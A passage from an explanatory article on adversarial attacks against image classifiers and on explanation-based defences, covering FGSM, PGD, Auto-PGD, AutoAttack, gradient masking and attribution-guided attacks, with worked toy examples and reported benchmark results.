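# Adaptive iterative attacks and defences based on explanations

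## What adversarial attacks and explanations are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the usual illustration, a network labels a photograph correctly, then labels it "ostrich" after a change too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and researchers have been proposing defences, and breaking most of them, ever since.

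One family of defences uses methods from explainable AI, which score each part of an input for its influence on a model's output. Some of these defences reject an input when the explanation of the model's decision looks unusual. Others train the model to have clearer explanations, in the hope that this also makes it more robust. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, though some deals with malware detection and time series. These defences work only if they withstand a competent attacker who tries to beat them, so the subject is at least as much about attacks as about explanations.

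### A classifier and its gradient

An image classifier takes a list of numbers $x$ (pixel intensities, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1) and returns a label. The last layer of the network outputs one raw score per class, called a logit and written $z_k$ for class $k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the predicted label is the class with the largest one. Training also needs a number for how wrong the network is on a given image. This is the loss $L(x, y)$, where $y$ is the correct label. The most common choice is cross-entropy, which is $-\log p_y$: close to 0 when nearly all the probability sits on the correct label, and large when little of it does.

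Training uses calculus to adjust the network's weights so that the loss falls. With the weights held fixed, the same calculus gives how much the loss, or a logit, would change if each pixel became a little brighter. The result is the input gradient, written $\nabla_x L$ for the loss, which has one number per pixel and takes a single backward pass to compute. Attacks and explanations both start from this gradient.

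### How large a change counts

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input $x'$ that the model misclassifies and whose distance from some natural input $x$ is at most $\epsilon$. This limit, called the perturbation budget, depends on how distance is measured. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), so an L2 budget allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest barely change. A common L∞ budget for small colour photographs is 0.031, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels. Some attacks search for the most damaging change within a fixed budget, while others search for the smallest change that flips the label.

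These norms are a convenience. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited", and outside images it can fail to capture what matters to an attacker. A malware author, for example, needs the altered program to keep working as malware and cares little how many bytes changed. Still, the norms allow researchers to make claims that an experiment can refute.

The direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set, that the digits were hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations designed to fool the network reduced its accuracy to 0% with roughly a sixteenth of the noise's strength. Testing with random noise is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

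### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest way to aim a perturbation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

Each pixel moves by exactly $\epsilon$, up if brightening it raises the loss and down if darkening it does.

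This invented example uses an image of three pixels, $x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.60)$, and a classifier with two classes, cat and dog. The cat logit minus the dog logit is $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$, so the label is "cat" when $s$ is positive. Here $s = 1.0 - 1.2 + 0.6 = 0.4$, the softmax gives cat a probability of 0.60, and cat is the correct answer. The gradient of the loss is about $(-0.80, +1.20, -0.40)$, and its signs are $(-, +, -)$. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, FGSM darkens pixels 1 and 3 and brightens pixel 2, which gives $x' = (0.40, 0.50, 0.50)$. Now $s = 0.8 - 1.5 + 0.5 = -0.2$, so the label changes to "dog".

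That perturbation has an L2 length of 0.17. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.17 would do slightly better by changing the pixels in proportion to the gradient, which lowers $s$ to about $-0.25$. But pixel 2 would then change by 0.14, which exceeds the L∞ budget, so the best attack depends on which norm limits the perturbation.

A change of 0.1 is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why a much smaller change is enough for real images. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, the sign step moves the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs while the largest change to any pixel stays at $\epsilon$. The toy model has $n = 3$ and $m = 2$, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 moved the score by 0.6. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so with the same average weight, an $\epsilon$ of 0.0001 would move the score by about the same amount.

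For a linear two-class model, the sign step is the worst change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network is only approximately linear near a given image, so a single step can miss the worst change. FGSM still made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits at the same budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the best possible perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual stronger test. It repeats small gradient steps and brings the image back inside the budget after each one.

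### Scoring an attack

All of this assumes the attacker can compute the gradient. White-box attackers can, because they know the complete model, including its weights. Black-box attackers don't have the weights, and may only be able to submit inputs and read the probabilities or the label. But adversarial examples often transfer between models, so a black-box attacker can instead build one against a substitute network, and it may fool the real one too.

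Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a given attack within a given budget. It is an upper estimate of the model's robustness, since a better attack can only lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues retrained a network on FGSM examples with their correct labels (adversarial training). It then misclassified 17.9% of new FGSM examples, so its robust accuracy against FGSM was about 82%. That result doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy against stronger attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because one working attack is enough to refute a defence.

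Detectors need different metrics. A detector computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it rejects, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both, so either rate alone is nearly meaningless, and careful researchers plot one against the other over all thresholds (an ROC curve). Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, and 10 of the 10,000 inputs it receives are attacks. It will catch nine or ten of the attacks and reject about 500 clean inputs.

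### Four ways to explain a decision

An attribution map gives each input feature a score for its influence on the model's output. Four methods recur in work on adversarial examples.

The input gradient is the oldest of these explanations for deep image classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) differentiate a class's logit with respect to the image and display the gradient's magnitude at each pixel.

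Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from an uninformative baseline $x'$ such as a black image, average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiply by how far each pixel has travelled:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to the difference between the output $F$ at the input and at the baseline.

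*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP starts with the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much each one shifts the expected output. It then averages each feature's shifts over all possible orders.

Leave-one-out masks a single feature, usually by setting it to 0, and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls.

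On the three-pixel cat, with all four applied to the score $s$, and with mid-grey (0.5 everywhere) as the average image for SHAP, they give this:

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| SHAP, mid-grey average | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Leave-one-out, masked with black | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

The methods disagree about whether pixel 2 counted for or against "cat", even though the model is simple enough to understand at a glance. None of them is wrong, because pixel 2 is brighter than black, which lowers the cat score, and darker than mid-grey, which raises it. An explanation depends on what the input is compared with, and whoever runs the method chooses that comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this for a case where integrated gradients and Shapley values split the credit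 differently, calling the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

### The explanation is also the attack direction

Simonyan and colleagues also interpret a large derivative in their saliency map as marking a pixel where the least change has the most effect on the class score. They therefore expect such pixels to lie on the object, but an attacker would also want to find them.

The correspondence is exact in the toy example, where the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the score multiplied by −0.40. The saliency map uses only the sizes of the gradient's entries, and FGSM uses only their signs. With more than two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the logits, so the attack direction may not exactly match the map for a single class, but both still come from the same backward pass.

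This closeness can suggest that explanations must offer some defence against attacks. That idea covers at least three different claims, which papers often treat as one.

One idea is that abnormal explanations reveal attacks. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that leave-one-out scores are more widely spread on adversarial images than on clean ones, and proposed rejecting images whose spread exceeds a threshold. They observed this for the attacks they tried. It carries over to other attacks only if an attacker cannot find a perturbation with an ordinary-looking explanation, and nothing in the definition of an adversarial example rules out such a perturbation. In the toy model, the input gradient is $(2, -3, 1)$ both before and after FGSM, so a detector that relied on that gradient map could not detect the attack.

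Another claim is that training a model for clear explanations makes it robust. The evidence people usually cite concerns the reverse effect, that of robustness on clarity. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that adversarial training left their network with more localised and interpretable weights. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a survey by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), reports studies suggesting that robust networks are easier for people to understand, but cautions that this still needed confirming. Even if robustness always brought clarity, that would not establish the claim. Testing it requires training a model for clarity alone and then attacking it properly.

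A stable explanation does not mean that the decision is robust. The toy model is an extreme case. Its gradient is the same at every image, yet any L∞ budget above 0.067 is enough to change the label from cat to dog. Linear models are special in having a constant gradient, but in deep networks too, the explanation or the label can change without the other changing much. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) catalogues attacks that change the explanation but not the label. It also covers backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger in the model through its training data, that change the label while the explanation stays much the same.

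### Two meanings of "adaptive"

The word "adaptive" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. One concerns the step size $\alpha$ that an iterative attack such as PGD uses at each iteration. A step-size-adaptive attack changes $\alpha$ as it runs, based on its own progress or gradients. This adaptation is part of the algorithm, and the same code runs unchanged against any differentiable model.

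Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, use "adaptive" in the other sense, for attacks designed against a specific defence. "Defence-aware" is a less ambiguous name. The attacker studies the defence, works out which part its security depends on, and writes a loss function that targets that part. Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen published defences this way, though nearly all had already been through an "adaptive" evaluation by their own designers. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of work cannot be automated.

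An attack can be adaptive in one sense but not the other. A tool with a clever step-size rule is unaware of the defence if it ignores the classifier's detector. An attack with a fixed step of 0.01 is still defence-aware if its hand-written loss covers both the classifier and the detector. A claim of robustness to "adaptive attacks" is therefore of little use until the reader knows which sense is meant.

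Attackers also differ in how much they know about the defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) distinguishes three kinds. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists, a limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained it but not its parameters, and a perfect-knowledge attacker knows both. Some defenders have since claimed security against only the zero-knowledge attacker. Athalye and Carlini (2018) reply in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that such security "is not useful", since even a black-box attacker may know that the defence exists.

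### Gradient masking

A defence can defeat gradient-based attacks without removing any adversarial examples. Suppose the three-pixel classifier first rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. Rounding leaves the original image unchanged, so the classifier still labels it "cat". A tiny change to any pixel now has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. This gives FGSM no direction in which to change the image, and the attack fails. But rounding also leaves the adversarial image $(0.40, 0.50, 0.50)$ unchanged, and the classifier still labels it "dog".

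This is called gradient masking. A defence's gradients become useless to an attack, so the model looks robust even though adversarial examples exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some contained steps with no usable derivative, like the rounding above. Others added randomness, so that any one gradient was mostly noise, or chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. An attacker can get around rounding simply by running the classifier forwards as it is and computing the gradient as if the rounding were not there. On the toy image, this recovers the original signs and the original adversarial example.

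It can be a sign of gradient masking if one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or an attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails. None of these signs is conclusive. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for treating masking as a matter of degree and measuring it in a network, as is done with overfitting.

Gradient masking also makes gradient explanations unreliable. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so a gradient explanation attributes none of the output to the variable, even though the variable entirely determines it. A gradient attack starting there would have no gradient to follow.

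## How an iterative attack sets its step size

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the attack alters the image, so FGSM's single step can miss the worst perturbation. An iterative attack takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The attacker has to choose the size of each step, and a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong.

### From FGSM to PGD

The simplest iterative attack, I-FGSM, repeats FGSM $T$ times with a step of $\epsilon/T$, so the steps can't add up to more than the budget $\epsilon$ and the attack needs no correction. But Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out that this ties the step size to the number of iterations. An attacker who wants a longer run has to start again with smaller steps.

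PGD removes that tie. It usually starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $P$ is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest allowed point. Under an L∞ budget the projection is simple: any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value goes back to the limit, and any pixel outside the range 0 to 1 goes back to 0 or 1. Under an L2 budget, PGD steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks the perturbation if it is too long.

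On the three-pixel cat, PGD gives the same result as FGSM because the model is linear. With $\alpha = 0.04$, a budget of 0.1 and the original image as the starting point, each pixel has changed by 0.04 after one step and 0.08 after two. The third step would bring the change to 0.12, but the projection cuts it to 0.10. Both PGD's advantage over FGSM and the difficulty of choosing its step size come entirely from curvature.

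### Why a fixed step stalls or overshoots

An invented example with one pixel shows the problems with steps that are too large or too small. As the pixel brightens, the loss rises to a low peak at +0.01, dips, rises to its highest point at +0.07 and then falls. The budget is 0.1. With a step of 0.04, PGD goes from 0 to 0.04 to 0.08, where the gradient has changed sign, so it returns to 0.04 and keeps alternating between those two values. With a step of 0.001, it reaches the low peak at 0.01 and stays there. More iterations don't help in either case. PGD reaches the highest point if it starts with a step of 0.04 and halves it whenever progress stops. From 0.08, a step of 0.02 overshoots to 0.06 and comes back, and a step of 0.01 then lands on 0.07.

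Real attacks show the same behaviour. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, Zhu (2023) found that more than half of the perturbation's entries were still changing sign at the end of the attack. Some of this flipping can help the search find the optimum, but an attack with a fixed step can't settle there. Zhu therefore adjusts the step size to counter the flipping.

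Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the loss under PGD levels off after a few iterations unless the step is extremely small, and such small steps don't give better results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. When a defence paper reports 1,000 steps of PGD, the loss may have levelled off after the first 20.

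The sign of a number is the number divided by its absolute value. As Tao and colleagues show, PGD's use of the sign function therefore makes it ordinary gradient ascent with a separate step size for each pixel, $\alpha / |g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the pixel's entry in the gradient. A pixel with a small gradient moves as far as one whose gradient is a thousand times larger. Tao and colleagues replace the sign with a scaling based on the accumulated gradients of earlier iterations, and prove that the resulting attack converges on convex problems. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the proof motivates the method but does not guarantee that it converges on such a network.

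In *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) multiply the raw gradient by a scaling factor instead of taking its sign. They note that with two pixels, a sign step can go in only eight directions, and the true gradient usually lies between them. On the three-pixel cat, the sign step is about 22 degrees away from the gradient. A small trained network sets a new scaling factor at each step. In their two-dimensional illustration, the steps start large and shrink near the optimum.

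The objection to using the gradient's sign is only partly right. When the budget limits the largest change to any pixel, a small sign step raises the loss more than any other step with the same largest change, so it is not an inaccurate substitute for a better step. Near a peak of the loss, however, changing every pixel by the same amount overshoots in most of them.

### Ada-FGSM

Ada-FGSM, the attack in *Adaptive iterative attack towards explainable adversarial robustness* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2020), divides a fixed upper bound on the total noise unequally among its iterations, taking larger steps in iterations when the gradient is larger. Shi and colleagues prove that, with the total noise bounded, the attack improves if the step size is positively correlated with the gradient at each step. Tao and colleagues describe the step size as a single number per iteration, so it is the same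 for every pixel.

A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. Let $G_t$ be the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries at step $t$. A sign step of size $\alpha_t$ then raises the loss by about $\alpha_t G_t$. If the $T$ steps add up to $\epsilon$, the total rise is

$$\sum_t \alpha_t G_t = \epsilon\,\bar{G} + T \cdot \mathrm{cov}(\alpha, G),$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the average of the $G_t$ and cov is the covariance, which is positive when large steps coincide with large gradients. Equal steps have zero covariance and give only the first term. Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.03 and the three gradients have sizes 6, 3 and 1. Three steps of 0.01 raise the loss by 0.10. Steps in proportion to the gradients (0.018, 0.009 and 0.003) raise it by 0.138.

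This calculation treats the gradients as fixed in advance, but in a real attack each step changes the next gradient. It also assumes that the steps add up to the budget, as they do in I-FGSM. In PGD they can add up to more. For example, 100 steps of $\epsilon/4$ cover a path of up to $25\epsilon$, much of it back and forth, so there is less need to ration step length.

A larger gradient also doesn't always mean a more useful step. Under cross-entropy, the gradient is small while the model is confident and grows as its confidence falls. On the three-pixel cat, the loss gradient is 0.40 times the score gradient at the original image and 0.55 times after FGSM has flipped the label. A rule that scales the step with the gradient's size would therefore take a larger step after the attack has succeeded than at the original image.

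In experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Shi and colleagues report higher success rates and larger drops in accuracy across several models. They also plot the attack's path and the contours of the gradient to explain why networks are vulnerable to attacks with a variable step. The word "explainable" in the title refers to these plots. Ada-FGSM adapts its step size but is not designed to account for defences, including those that inspect explanations.

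### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein instead adjust the step size based on whether the loss is still rising. Their Auto-PGD begins with very large steps to explore the allowed region and halves the step size when progress slows. The number of iterations is the only setting the user has to choose.

Each iteration first takes an ordinary PGD step from the current image $x^{(k)}$ to a provisional point $z$, and then blends it with the previous move:

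$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big).$$

The second term, momentum, keeps a quarter of the previous move, which steadies the search while the steps are large. The first step size is $2\epsilon$, large enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other.

At certain iterations, called checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. It does so if either of two conditions holds:

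1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The algorithm did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition catches cycles that the first would miss. Suppose the loss rises for three steps, falls back to where it started on the fourth, and repeats. Exactly 75% of the steps raise the loss, so the first condition doesn't apply, yet the attack makes no progress. Whenever the algorithm halves the step size, it also continues from the image with the highest loss so far. A smaller step makes the search more local, so it makes sense to search around the best point found.

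The checkpoints are fixed fractions $p_j$ of the total number of iterations, rounded up. They start at $p_0 = 0$ and $p_1 = 0.22$ and continue with

$$p_{j+1} = p_j + \max(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\ 0.06).$$

Each interval is thus 0.03 shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 0.06. With 100 iterations, the first interval is 22, the next is 19 and the last two are 6:

| Checkpoint | Iterations since the last one | Rises needed to avoid halving under condition 1 | Step size if every checkpoint halves it |
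|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | $\epsilon$ |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | $\epsilon/2$ |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | $\epsilon/4$ |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | $\epsilon/8$ |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | $\epsilon/16$ |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | $\epsilon/32$ |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | $\epsilon/64$ |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | $\epsilon/128$ |

With 1,000 iterations the first checkpoint comes at iteration 220, so a longer run also explores for longer. Croce and Hein saw this in the loss curves. With more iterations the loss rose more slowly and finished higher, while PGD with momentum levelled off at a lower value for each of the seven step sizes they tried, from $2\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon/100$.

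A broader comparison covered 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. It tested Auto-PGD against six versions of PGD, which used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD found more adversarial examples than the best of the six on 32 of the 43 networks. This is a demanding test because the best version can differ from network to network. Auto-PGD did worse mainly on networks with gradient masking, where PGD worked best with its largest step size, $2\epsilon$.

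Auto-PGD's gain over PGD is smaller than one would expect from the count. With cross-entropy loss, the version of PGD that was most often the best left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. Changing only the loss function in Auto-PGD lowered this to 48.53%. On these networks, the choice of loss mattered several times more than the choice of step size.

### When cross-entropy gives no direction

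In terms of the logits $z_k$ and probabilities $p_k$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

If the model is almost certain of the correct label, $p_y$ is close to 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the formula has a weight near zero. PGD can still move, because the sign function turns even a tiny gradient into a full step. But it stops if the weights are so small that the computer rounds them to exactly zero.

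A model can reach that point without becoming more robust. Suppose someone multiplies the logits of the three-pixel classifier by 1,000. The order of the logits doesn't change, so every image keeps its label, and the adversarial example from the previous section still works. But the cat logit now leads by 400 instead of 0.4, which makes the probability of "dog" about $10^{-174}$. The usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to 0, so the attack has no gradient to follow.

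Croce and Hein found the same effect in a published network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Almost every entry of its gradient was exactly zero, and PGD was ineffective. When they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's predictions, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

One alternative is to maximise the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$. This is the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. It skips the softmax, so confidence doesn't flatten it, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits, and an extreme scale could in principle cause trouble again. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides that scale out:

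$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_y}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}},$$

where $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $z_{\text{1st}}$ and $z_{\text{3rd}}$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the logits for cat, dog and bird are 5, 3 and 1, and the correct answer is cat, the DLR loss is $(3-5)/(5-1) = -0.5$. Multiplying all three logits by 1,000, or adding 1,000 to each, leaves it at $-0.5$. The loss lies between $-1$ and 0 while the label is correct and becomes positive once it is wrong.

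On individual networks, the CW loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better, so DLR's advantage is mostly that its worst results are less bad.

The DLR loss also has a targeted version, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$. It replaces the numerator with $z_t - z_y$ and the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest. If the denominator were left unchanged, an attack aimed at the third-placed class would have the same two logits in the numerator and denominator, so the loss would stay at $-1$ and its gradient at zero. Targeting the nine most likely wrong classes in turn gave a stronger attack than the untargeted version with five random restarts in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the hundred-class CIFAR-100. In one case it lowered robust accuracy by a further 12 points.

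### AutoAttack

No single attack works best on every model, so Croce and Hein combined four into a suite called AutoAttack. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy loss and one with the targeted DLR loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that uses random search instead of gradients. The suite's settings are fixed, so a defender can't weaken the test by tuning them badly. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

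Four CIFAR-10 defences from their evaluation show what the variety is for. One is the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues (2018). The others are by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), whose network had the vanishing gradients, Xiao and colleagues (2020) and Pang and colleagues (2020). The figures are percentages of images still classified correctly, under an L∞ budget of about 0.031:

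| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
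| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

The network by Pang and colleagues still classifies 89% of the images correctly under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but none when the same algorithm uses the DLR loss. On the network by Xiao and colleagues, FAB finds no adversarial examples, and a black-box attack succeeds more often than every white-box one, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. All the gradient attacks give nearly the same result on the adversarially trained network, and AutoAttack lowers its published robust accuracy by only three points.

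Across 49 deterministic models, mostly from recent conference papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 of the models and more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of JARN, a network trained for clearer gradients, fell from 15.5% to 0.26%. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. Some of the original figures come from only part of the test set, so noise may explain differences of about a point, but not differences of 30 points.

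Croce and Hein also tested nine settings of defences that add randomness to the classifier. They averaged 20 gradient computations for each Auto-PGD step. Robust accuracy was again below the reported figure in all nine settings, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. Stronger attacks may exist, so the robustness it measures is an upper estimate.

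### Test suites in 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard attack suite. The public leaderboard RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*) uses it to rank models, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the leaderboard's standard tool. The RobustBench paper acknowledges that defence-aware evaluations have been very useful, but they take a lot of time and follow no common procedure. It argues that a fixed suite can mostly estimate robustness accurately, provided that the leaderboard restricts which kinds of model it accepts.

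Researchers have since found attacks that beat AutoAttack even on ordinary classifiers. The Margin Decomposition attack deals with a form of masking in which one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than the other and misdirects the attack. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature, Margin Decomposition outperforms AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticise comparing models at a single fixed perturbation budget. As the budget grows, robust accuracy falls faster in some models than in others, so the curves can cross, and the ranking depends on the budget chosen. When they moved the budget away from RobustBench's reference value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking under the L2 norm.

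Their alternative is a set of attacks that each look for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label. The smallest successful perturbations for all the images determine the robust accuracy at every perturbation budget. An algorithm chooses which attacks to include and how many passes through the model each may use. The L2 version matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences held back for testing, with 4,000 passes per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. The L∞ version did so on 10 of the 13.

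Scionis and colleagues can also measure how close a suite comes to the best result from their whole pool of attacks, which isn't possible with AutoAttack. But the pool contains only known attacks, and nobody knows how far its best result is from the true worst case.

### What AutoAttack does not attack

AutoAttack's larger limitation against explanation-based defences is that it uses only the classifier's logits and searches for an input that makes some other logit exceed the correct one. It does not target any other part of the defence.

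A defence with dummy classes shows how much this can matter. The network has an extra dummy output for each real class. Training steers adversarial images of cats towards "dummy cat", and at test time the system converts "dummy cat" back into "cat". Suppose an attack produces logits of 2 for cat, 3 for dog and 5 for dummy cat. The attack has succeeded by AutoAttack's criterion, because cat no longer has the highest logit, but the system still answers "cat".

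*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a loss that lowers the scores of the correct class and its dummy together, with weights that change during the attack. The measured robust accuracy of a leading dummy-class defence fell from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% under DAWA, because AutoAttack's objective was unsuited to this kind of defence and had overstated its robustness.

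A detector poses the same problem, except that its score isn't among the logits. AutoAttack counts an image as broken once the classifier mislabels it, whether or not a detector would reject that image. A detector that catches most of AutoAttack's images has therefore passed a test only against a zero-knowledge attacker. In a proper test, the attacker includes the detector in the optimisation, for instance by adding its score to the loss or by stepping at right angles to either the classifier's or the detector's gradient. A better step-size rule does not help with this, because it only improves the search for images that do well on the given loss.

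### Choosing pixels by their attribution

An attacker can also use explanations directly to choose which features to change. *DI-AA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) does this with deep Taylor decomposition, an attribution method that passes a class's logit backwards through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the input features. The scores are never negative and add up to the logit. Wang and colleagues prefer this method to integrated gradients because it needs no baseline.

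DI-AA ranks the features by their scores and allows only the top one to change. It then takes gradient steps that lower the correct class's logit, with a penalty on the L2 length of the perturbation. If the label hasn't changed after a set number of steps, it allows the next feature to change too and continues. It stops at the first misclassification, which limits the number of altered features.

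Wang and colleagues tested DI-AA against six other attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of network-intrusion records. On ordinary networks, its perturbations were similar in size to AutoAttack's or smaller. On adversarially trained networks, it had the highest success rate. Neither result shows that the attribution scores make the attack stronger. Most of the attacks in AutoAttack search for any adversarial example within the budget and do not try to minimise the change. DI-AA penalises large perturbations but sets no hard limit on them, so its success rate is not directly comparable with a robust accuracy at a fixed $\epsilon$.

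Attribution may also be the wrong guide. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave the three pixels of the cat scores of 1.0, −1.2 and 0.6. An attacker who starts with the feature that contributed most to "cat" would choose pixel 1 and have to darken it by just over 0.20 to change the label. Brightening pixel 2 by just over 0.13 also changes the label. An attacker using the plain input gradient would have found this smaller change, because the gradient's largest entry in magnitude is the −3 for pixel 2.

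## Detectors that look for unusual explanations

DI-AA uses attribution scores to decide which features to attack. Explanation-based detectors use such scores the other way round, to catch attacks.

### Why an attack may disturb the explanation

An ordinary attacker needs a wrong label and an image close to the original, but doesn't need to keep the explanation normal. *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the projection in PGD limits how far the pixels can move, while nothing limits the gradient map. The map of an attacked image can therefore look unusual.

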